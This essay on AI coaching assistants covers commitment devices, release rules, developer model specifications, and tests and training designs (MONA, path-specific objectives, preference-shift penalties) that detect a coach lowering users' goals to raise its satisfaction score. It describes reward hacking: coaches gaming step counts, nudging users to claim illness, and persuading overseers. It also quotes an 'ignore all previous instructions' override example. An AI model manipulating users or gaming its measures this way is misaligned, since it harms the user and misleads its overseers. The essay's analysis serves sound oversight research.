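A commitment device is an arrangement that makes a plan harder or more expensive to abandon, such as a savings account that charges for early withdrawals. Field experiments suggest that these devices help some people a great deal and that others choose them badly.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the Philippines an account in which they could deposit money for six months. They got the money back if they then passed a urine test for nicotine and its by-product cotinine, and it went to charity if they failed. Only 11% of the smokers offered an account accepted. But smokers randomly chosen to receive the offer, including those who declined it, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. If the offer helped only those who accepted, about 27 more of every 100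 of them passed than would have without it.

The difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months, six months after the contracts had ended. A urine test also doesn't rely on people's own reports, so this is good evidence that binding people can produce the change they asked for, at least for the small minority who want to be bound.

John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied savings accounts in the same country. Low-income customers chose a plan of regular payments and the penalty for breaking it. The offer raised bank savings substantially on average, but 55% of those who opened an account defaulted on their plan. John suggests that many had chosen penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems, so they paid for a commitment that didn't work.

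This can happen with Alice's run. Suppose she will later lose a deposit worth *P* if she skips it. On the day, running is better than skipping by 0.5 × (10 + *P*) − 6, which is positive only if *P* is more than 2. With a deposit of 1, the result is −0.5, so she skips the run and loses the deposit as well. She could easily choose too small a deposit if she underestimated her bias. If she thought she multiplied future payoffs by 0.6 instead of 0.5, she would expect a deposit of 1 to be enough, because 0.6 × 11 − 6 = 0.6.

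In theory, a small incentive can sometimes be enough if it comes at the right point. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) analyses a person who can complete a series of stages for a bigger reward or stop early for a smaller one. If she foresees that she will stop at a later stage, she may see no point in reaching it, and the same reasoning about each earlier stage can lead her to stop at the start. Slightly increasing the final reward gives her a reason to finish, and so to complete each earlier stage. But this works only if she predicts her own behaviour accurately, which many of John's savers apparently did not do.

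Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 people at a gym a choice between a fixed payment and one they would receive only if they went to the gym often enough over the following weeks. The conditional payment was never larger, so the only reason to prefer it was to put pressure on oneself. Many people chose it, and they exercised more as a result. Oddly, though, about half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one that paid only if they went less often.

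It is hard to see what self-control problem both contracts would solve. Carrera and colleagues attribute some of the demand to noise in how people valued the contracts and to mistaken beliefs about their own present bias. People who accepted were not noticeably more present-biased than people who declined. The researchers estimated that offering these contracts made people worse off on balance, even though it increased exercise.

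This weakens the idea that a coach can learn what problem someone has by offering her a choice between binding and flexibility. It also suggests that Alice's instruction to refuse all future requests is weaker evidence than it looks, since she may have said it only because it sounded like something a determined person would say. A coach could describe exactly what it would refuse and ask her to confirm the rule a few days later, before it takes effect.

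### A release rule for the walker

A release rule is a condition, agreed in advance, under which the user may drop or ease the goal. It leaves the coach less to decide when the user asks to ease off. This matters because a model's preference for later rewards can depend on its instructions. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning-focused models chose later rewards when the prompt was future-oriented. A sentence in a developer's prompt might therefore determine whether a coach favours what the user wanted earlier or what they want now.

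The walker might agree to the following rule:

| What she tells the coach | What happens |
|---|---|
| "My knee hurts" | The coach lowers the target immediately, until she says the knee is better |
| "I can't face it tonight" | She skips the walk, and the goal stays at 8,000 |
| "Make it 5,000 from now on" | The change takes effect in three days if she still wants it |
| "I want to stop this" | The coaching ends immediately |

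The waiting period relies on the difference between costs now and costs later. Suppose Alice can cancel tomorrow's run but not today's. If she is only tempted, she values tomorrow's run at 2 and keeps it. If a sore knee has raised the cost to 11 and will still hurt tomorrow, that run is worth 0.5 × (10 − 11) = −0.5, so she cancels it. The delay gives her a reason to reveal which case applies, so the coach doesn't have to guess.

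The wait has to last longer than the temptation. Three days might be enough for someone bored with a walking goal, but a smoker who asks to abandon her attempt to quit in its first week may feel just as bad three days later. During the wait, the coach could show her a note she wrote when she set the goal, but it should otherwise leave her alone rather than try to persuade her. None of the three field experiments tested a waiting period like this, so the idea rests only on the model and common sense.

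The stated grounds cover cases where waiting would be harmful or pointless, such as pain, illness, a doctor's advice or a death in the family. She shouldn't have to prove any of them, for example by producing a medical certificate for a sore knee. But she should give the reason in her own words. If the coach can suggest reasons and is scored on completed plans, it may start prompting her to say she is ill so that it can make the plan easier to complete. "I've thought about it and no longer want this" is also a good reason, although it is the one for which the wait is most useful.

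The exit has to stay open because the other parts of the rule can fail. She may have made the rule while unwell, or the coach may misunderstand her, and nobody should have to argue with software to be free of it. She can avoid the wait by leaving and starting again at 5,000, but that is a new goal, and the app should record it alongside the old one. The wait can still work, because someone who wants an evening on the sofa may not want to abandon the whole project to get it. The coach must not exploit that reluctance by hiding the exit or using a crying cartoon mascot to make her feel guilty.

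Under a similar rule, the assistant could remind Alice of her instruction and decline to order the burger that evening. The assistant would then have kept its promise, but she could still order the burger herself or cancel the arrangement on the spot.

A rule that delays only requests for easier goals works only if the harder goal is healthier, and for some users it isn't. A person with a history of disordered eating should be able to ease a diet immediately, and any request to make it stricter should at least wait for a clinician.

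### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

General assistants work under their developers' written rules, which cover immediate wishes and long-term interests more broadly. Anthropic released the current constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026 (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*). Under *Claude's Constitution*, the model is meant to consider what users want from the particular exchange, their deeper goals, their right to make decisions about their own lives, and their long-term wellbeing.

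All of these apply to Alice, and some of them conflict. The burger is her immediate desire, and better health is her deeper goal. Anthropic illustrates autonomy with a user who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude may voice its concerns but should still try to do what the user wants, which suggests that Claude should order Alice's food. But Anthropic also wants Claude to support only reliance a person would endorse on reflection, and says the situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, which gives Alice's first request some weight.

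Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, so it leaves Claude to weigh these considerations while avoiding paternalism. But it accepts that clear rules make sense when a lack of firm commitments would "create exploitable incentives for manipulation". A coach whose score improves when its user lowers her goal seems to be such a case, so a release rule would fit Anthropic's approach quite well.

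The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) comes closer to letting the present self decide. A user's later instruction supersedes an earlier one that it contradicts. The model should consider the user's intent and may politely push back if a request seems to be against her interests, but it should respect her final decision. So by default, Alice would get a reminder and, if she still wanted it, the burger. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes on teenagers, false premises and the model's limits, among other things, but no change to this principle.

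A user's attempt to bind herself could have more force if the company that built the coaching app supported it. OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users'. In one of its examples, a developer has told a maths tutor to give hints but not solutions. When a student tells the tutor to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, the tutor should give another hint. Anthropic also lets businesses that build on Claude restrict what their users can change. The developer of a coaching app could therefore tell the model to apply the release rule each user has agreed to. Without such an instruction, the user can cancel her earlier request by making a new one.

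OpenAI also has a rule for assistants that carry out longer tasks, such as booking a trip. The assistant and the user agree on a scope, and the assistant may not go beyond it without the user's approval, even if that seems to be in the user's best interest. Applied to coaching, this rule would stop a coach from quietly lowering the walker's target. But the coach could still ask her to approve a lower one when she is tired, so the waiting period should apply to the coach's suggestions as well as her own.

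These documents describe intended behavior, and both companies say their models don't always follow it. A more basic problem is that a long conversation may not preserve the user's original instruction. OpenAI says that when a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the system shortens it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed. If the app hasn't stored Alice's instruction elsewhere, the assistant may order her burger with no record that she asked it not to.

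## Which tests tell requested change from the shortcut?

Any test of a goal revision starts with a stored copy of the user's original request, because the coach can't be checked against a request the app has deleted. Suppose the walker's app has kept hers. She began at 4,000 steps a day with a target of 8,000. By week five she had reached 4,600, and she has stayed there since. In week six the coach told her that 5,000 would suit her better, and she agreed.

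Seven tests can help show whether this was good coaching or the satisfaction shortcut, though all of them get some cases wrong. Some need only her own record, and others need data on many users.

### Tests on her own record

The easiest test is whether the app still reports her progress against the original target as well as the new one, counting steps the same way for both. At 4,600 steps, she has reached 92% of the new target and 58% of the old one. If the app showed only the current figure, her progress would appear to have jumped from 58% to 92% overnight, even though she had walked no more than before. *GROW* (2026) describes an AI coach that does something similar with students' values. It invites students to reflect on them at the start and uses their answers as a reference point in later conversations about goals.

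This test would wrongly fail a coach that had a good reason to hide an old goal. Someone recovering from an eating disorder, for example, shouldn't have to see every morning how far she is above her old target of 1,000 calories. The test would also wrongly pass a coach that showed both percentages after persuading the walker that only obsessive people care about 8,000 steps.

Another test is whether the user proposed the revision herself or the coach based it on a fact that she can check and that neither of them knew when she set the goal. The walker's revision fails because the coach proposed it and "would suit you better" isn't a fact. If the coach had pointed out that she had missed her target on 40 of the last 42 days, that would have been a new fact, but it would have been as good a reason to change the plan as to change the target.

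One test is whether the user is the first to say that the goal is too hard. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (2026) includes an exchange that passes this test. A user says that they set rather unrealistic goals, and the coach replies that adjusting goals is normal and asks which part feels unrealistic. But a coach can also prompt users to say so by asking them every evening whether the target feels like too much.

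An AI model that reads transcripts for who proposed what may miss this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used such a model to judge whether replies could disempower the user. The model sometimes judged identical advice differently only because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". A coach could easily learn to add the phrase. The test can also be too strict, since some goals were a mistake from the start. If the walker copied 8,000 from a colleague without thinking, a coach that says so may be helping her, although nothing has changed.

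A third test is to tell her how the developer scores the coach and see whether she still accepts the revision. Before the revision takes effect, the app might display, "This coach scores better when you complete your plans, and you would complete more of them at 5,000." If she then goes back to 8,000, the revision fails the test. Some developers could write such a notice from their own documents. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), for example, describes a health-coach agent whose designers aimed to improve user engagement and satisfaction, and notes that users' goals often change during the conversation.

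People may notice influence and still go along with it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants whose AI adviser used personal context felt more influenced by it than the others did, but they didn't rate it any less favourably. Recognising the influence did not appear to help them resist it. The walker could similarly read the notice and accept 5,000 because it sounds restful. A more suspicious user might instead turn down a target that her doctor would have recommended.

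### Comparing coaches and counting revisions

The developer could test whether a coach not scored on satisfaction would have proposed the same thing by giving the walker's record up to week six to a second coach, identical except that its training score came from an outside measure such as a fitness test. Chatbots' replies vary, so the developer should repeat this many times with both coaches. If the satisfaction-scored coach proposes a cut in 70 of 100 attempts and the other in 20, the scoring probably strongly influenced the advice she got.

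Being able to rerun a conversation in this way is an advantage of studying software, since researchers can't do it with a human coach. But by the time the second coach starts, the first has been talking to the user for five weeks. If the first coach has already made her less ambitious, the second will see from her messages that she no longer much wants to walk 8,000 steps, and may propose 5,000 too. The two coaches may also share a tendency to agree with people, acquired before either was scored on anything.

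With data on every user, the developer can also check whether revisions mostly lower targets, by counting the increases and cuts and adding up their sizes. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) similarly recommends that research on beliefs measure the direction and size of a shift as well as whether people accepted the AI's answer. Size matters because a coach could make as many increases as cuts and still lower targets overall. If it raised 500 targets by 100 steps and cut 500 by 3,000, the average change would be a cut of 1,450 steps.

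If four fifths of the revisions lower the target, the developer has reason to look more closely at the walker's revision, but the proportion doesn't show whether that revision was the shortcut. An honest coach might mostly lower targets in February because so many people set unrealistic ones in January. And a coach that left every target unchanged but loosened what counts towards it, for example by counting an evening's cooking as a walk, would pass the test.

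### Tests on what happens later

The next test is whether an outside measure improves after the revision. The walker's watch shows 4,600 steps a day both before and after week six, so the easier target hasn't made her walk more, and the revision fails. This is the hardest test for a coach to pass by argument alone. But a coach that rightly eased the target of someone with an injured knee would also fail it, because that person's steps should drop. The walker's unchanged step count could also be a success if she would otherwise have given up. And the watch can't record whether she has come to want to walk, which was half of her request.

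The last test is whether she still endorses the revision after time away from the coach. For two weeks the coach sends her nothing. Then a plain form, which the coach didn't write, shows her the original request in her own words and the new target, and asks which she wants. If she chooses 8,000, the revision fails. (The three-day wait in a release rule is a short version of this, though three days may be too little for a month of persuasion to wear off.)

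This test misses lasting influence. Alice, who came to approve of her unhealthy diet, might go on approving of it for years. The test can also reject a good revision, because the walker gets a break from the effort as well as from the coach. Present bias makes next month's walks look easier than tonight's, so after two idle weeks she may choose 8,000 as casually as she did on the first day. Asking her again after she has tried a few walks at each target would help with this second problem.

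### An audit of 2,000 users

A fairer comparison gives each coach its own users from the beginning. For example, an auditor could randomly assign 2,000 new users, 1,000 to each of two versions of a coach that differ only in how the developer scored them in training. Over three months, the version scored on satisfaction might advise 300 of its users to lower their target, while the version scored on an outside measure might advise 120.

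Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in knee health and ambition. The 95% range for the difference is roughly 145 to 215 users per 1,000, so chance would rarely produce a gap this large. The auditor can therefore conclude that scoring the coach on satisfaction caused about 180 more users in every 1,000 to receive this advice.

The auditor can't say which users they were, because each person met only one of the coaches. It needn't even be true that exactly 180 people would have had different advice. All three columns below fit the audit's results:

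| Number of users per 1,000 | Full overlap | Some overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coaches would advise a cut | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| Only the satisfaction-scored coach would | 180 | 220 | 300 |
| Only the other coach would | 0 | 40 | 120 |

The middle column is quite plausible. Some proud people with bad knees hate being told to ease off, so a coach scored on their satisfaction might not tell them to. The other coach would advise them to walk less, so that they don't injure themselves and stop altogether.

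The difference also doesn't show that the extra advice was bad, or that the 120 users were well advised. A coach scored on step counts scores higher when people keep walking, even if they should rest, so it may have advised too few users or the wrong ones. The auditor could ask clinicians to review a sample of cases from both groups without telling them which coach was involved. Suppose they judged 30% of the satisfaction-scored coach's cuts to be justified, and 75% of the other's. That would be 90 justified cuts in each group, with 210 unjustified ones in the first and 30 in the second. The clinicians would also need to review users who got no such advice, because otherwise they would miss injured users whom both coaches encouraged to keep walking.

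The auditor should compare the results of all 1,000 users in one group with those of all 1,000 in the other. Comparing only the 300 with the 120 would be misleading, because the coaches may have picked different sorts of people.

### How often people change their answers anyway

Counting changed targets can catch a coach that lowers someone's ambitions without suggesting a number, which counting advice might miss. But people also change their stated targets when nobody has influenced them, so a change alone doesn't show that the coach caused it.

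In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The 404 people in the analysis completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, and six of the choices appeared twice in every session. People changed their answers to these repeated choices about 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice, and more often when the choice was difficult.

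If users changed their minds about their targets as often as people did when choosing between kidney patients, between 60 and 200 of every 1,000 would give a different answer the second time with no coach involved. An auditor who found that 150 of a coach's 1,000 users had changed their targets couldn't tell whether the coach had any effect. The audit needs its own baseline, because these figures can't simply be subtracted from a coach's results. Choosing between kidney patients isn't much like choosing a number of steps, and random changes should raise targets as well as lower them.

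*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) tested an AI career coach against a written questionnaire on the same topics and against no support. An auditor could similarly estimate how many users would lower their target without a coach by adding a third group of 1,000 users who only restate their target on a form, on the dates when the others talk to a coach. If 100 of them lower it, compared with 260 of those with the satisfaction-scored coach, that coach accounts for about 160 of the 260 cuts.

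A baseline still doesn't separate good changes of mind from bad ones. Some participants in the kidney study came to rely more on the factor they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell from the choices alone whether this reflected fatigue or clearer views, and they recommend collecting people's reasons too. A coaching app could do this whenever a target changes.

### Separating the goal from the score

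Tests detect the shortcut after a coach has taken it. Some researchers have tried to design systems with less incentive to take it, but for a coaching assistant this is hard to do without also removing the incentive to help.

The simplest design stores the target where only the user can edit it, and has a person or a separate part of the system approve any cut the coach proposes. *MONA* (2025) describes a way to train a coach on this principle, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The developer rewards each action for its immediate result and for where an overseer judges it is likely to lead, but gives no credit for later rewards. A coach trained this way would get no credit for cutting a walker's target to 5,000 steps from the plans the walker completes at that target next month.

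The coach could still help her to change. A coach that looked only one week ahead had little reason to start anyone on a difficult plan, but here the overseer can approve of a hard first month because of what it should achieve by the tenth week. The overseer is also the weak point, because the system can still gain by influencing the approval it gets now. *MONA* includes a proof that the system loses its incentive to influence later states and rewards, but that doesn't stop it from making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. The coach might therefore learn to write notes that persuade the overseer that lunchtime walks will work, whether or not they will.

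*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) discusses recommendation systems that slowly shift what their users like. It describes MONA as well suited to this problem in principle, but identifies the core difficulty as getting an approval signal that captures genuine user value. If the walker herself is the overseer and rates how nice a plan sounds, the developer has reintroduced the satisfaction signal.

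### No credit for changing the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the world into a robust part and a delicate part. Something is delicate if it is hard to write down what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's preferences are one of their main examples. They train the system only on the reward that its actions bring about without going through the delicate part, so each action earns the reward it would have brought if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action.

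They illustrate this with a robot fetching an ice cream. The long path is worth 1, because the ice cream will have melted. The short path is worth 10, but someone is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as though the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. Pushing them then gains nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

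When the coach considers suggesting that a walker lower her target from 8,000 steps to 5,000, it can calculate her satisfaction as though the target will stay at 8,000. If she walks 4,600 steps, her satisfaction is 0.58 with or without the suggestion, so the coach has no reason to make it. If her doctor lowers the target, the coach can work with the new one. But it would do the same after a cut it had caused by accident, so the app still needs to store the original target.

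The default can be the user's current preferences, an assumed rule for how preferences drift, or how they would change under some trusted policy. These choices resemble the objectives that held the user to her original request or to what she would have wanted without the coach, and they have much the same problems.

Path-specific objectives can remove the coach's reason to bring about the change the walker asked for, though they don't forbid it. Suppose a reminder would get her to walk 300 more steps a day, while a conversation about what she used to enjoy would add 800 by making her want to walk. If her desire to walk counts as delicate, the coach gets credit only for the 300 steps, so it sends the reminder. The developer could instead treat her target as delicate but not her desire to walk, since she asked for help with it. The coach would then have a reason to increase that desire by any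 method that works, including guilt. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

Removing a system's incentive to change users' preferences doesn't stop it from changing them. In a simulation of a recommendation system, users became more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed this drift with little loss of accuracy, but preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Similarly, a coach that asked every evening whether the target was too hard might lower people's ambitions without any incentive to do so. Path-specific training is also difficult in practice because it requires knowing what the user would have wanted if the coach had acted differently, which experiments generally can't reveal over more than one step.

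### Penalising shifts in preference

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how a recommendation system changes users' preferences and to penalize it for doing so. They train a model on past data to predict how preferences would shift under a new system before anyone releases it. They then score the system's choices against users' preferences at that moment, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They add the three scores, so a system scores worse if it pleases users only by changing their preferences.

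They tested this on simulated users, with a system trained to maximise the total over ten steps:

| Score by users' | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system without the penalty scored best when judged by users' changed preferences, but slightly worse than nothing by their original ones. With the penalty, it scored moderately lower on the first measure but better than nothing on the second. Some of the improvement in the last two rows is expected, because the researchers trained the penalised system on those scores. They also designed the simulation to reward manipulation. The penalty worked nearly as well when the system trained on predicted preferences instead of the true ones, which is more encouraging.

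In the walker's case, weighting the three scores equally would make the shortcut less attractive but wouldn't remove the incentive to take it. Cutting her target to 5,000 steps raises her current satisfaction from 0.575 to 0.92, a gain of 0.345, and doesn't change the other two scores if she would otherwise have kept wanting 8,000. A coach scored only on current satisfaction would have to get her to walk 2,760 more steps a day to gain as much without changing her target. With all three scores, 920 more steps would be enough because each extra step counts three times, but getting her to walk them is still much harder than sending one soothing message. To make the shortcut unattractive, the developer would have to give the original standard far more weight or drop current satisfaction altogether.

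The penalty gives the requested change only partial credit. Extra steps count in full, but if the user comes to enjoy walking in the rain, only one of the three scores will reflect it. Carroll and colleagues themselves warn against a system that tries to keep preferences static. The natural baseline for a coach would be random coaching, which is hard to define.

### Keeping a record of what she wanted

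*Constructive Alignment* objects to relying on a snapshot of someone's preferences and proposes five constraints on how those preferences change over time. A system should avoid setting a person's wants against her deeper values, bring about changes she endorses afterwards, limit how far and how fast it shifts her preferences, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

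The limit on influence is the most specific test. At each moment *t*, Δ(*t*) is the distance between the preferences the walker is expected to have with the coach and those she would have under a baseline. Δ(*t*) must never exceed a maximum, and the sum of these distances must stay within a budget. A coach that talked her out of her goal would soon reach the maximum.

But so would a coach that did what she asked. *Constructive Alignment* describes the maximum as a limit on the speed of change, but the printed formula limits how far she can ever be from the baseline, however slowly she gets there. The budget is even stranger for a coach because it counts the distance again every week. If she comes to love walking and stays that way, her lasting success eventually uses up the budget, while a brief enthusiasm does not. Counting only new changes could fix this.

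The choice of baseline matters more. If the baseline is no coach, all the help the user asked for counts as influence, and the framework itself treats a no-intervention baseline as insufficient for problems such as addiction. For education, the suggested baseline is a human tutor. A good human coach could be the baseline here, so that the limit on influence would apply only to changes such a coach would not have brought about.

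The framework is a sketch and has no experiments behind it. It doesn't prescribe a log, but an app could apply the same idea modestly by keeping one that records the date of each revision, the old and new goals, who proposed the change, the reason, and the exact question the user answered. The log should include the question's wording because, as *Constructive Alignment* explains, asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. "Shall we make this easier?" and "Do you still want 8,000?" will probably get different answers. Such a log would allow any change she might want and make most of the seven tests possible. It would also help her see where the coaching is going in time to redirect it, which Ammann's criterion for legitimate change requires.

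### When the outside measure becomes the score

A coach scored only on an outside measure, and not on the user's satisfaction, can still improve its score without bringing about the change the measure stands for. It could tell the walker to carry her phone around the house, so that the phone counts steps she was already taking. It could tell a dieter to skip breakfast before a weigh-in. A breath test detects only recent smoking, so a coach that knew the test date could get its user to stop the day before. A coach could also raise its average by discouraging the users least likely to succeed until they left.

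Users can game a measure as well. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models people who act as if they were a different type of person to get better incentives, and compares what they gain with what they lose by pretending. If an app pays the walker a dollar for each target she meets and bases her targets on her recent steps, she loses a few dollars by being lazy for a week but then gets easier targets for several weeks.

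Developers can ban each trick as they find it, but this may be slow. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a counselling model whose training added penalties over time. By step 5 it had a penalty for telling clients they had realised something before they agreed that they had, by step 47 one for openings such as "Nice", and by step 87 one for hedging an observation with a disclaimer. These rules are sensible, but a coach could obey all three and still talk someone out of her goal.

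It helps to use several measures that are hard to game with the same trick, such as a step count from a watch and a timed walk, and to choose the test dates at random. It also helps to keep one measure, such as the timed walk, out of the coach's training and selection. The coach then has had no chance to learn how to raise it, so a rising step count with no improvement in the timed walk is a good reason to investigate. Once the developer starts using timed walk results to choose between versions of the coach, the auditor will need a different measure.
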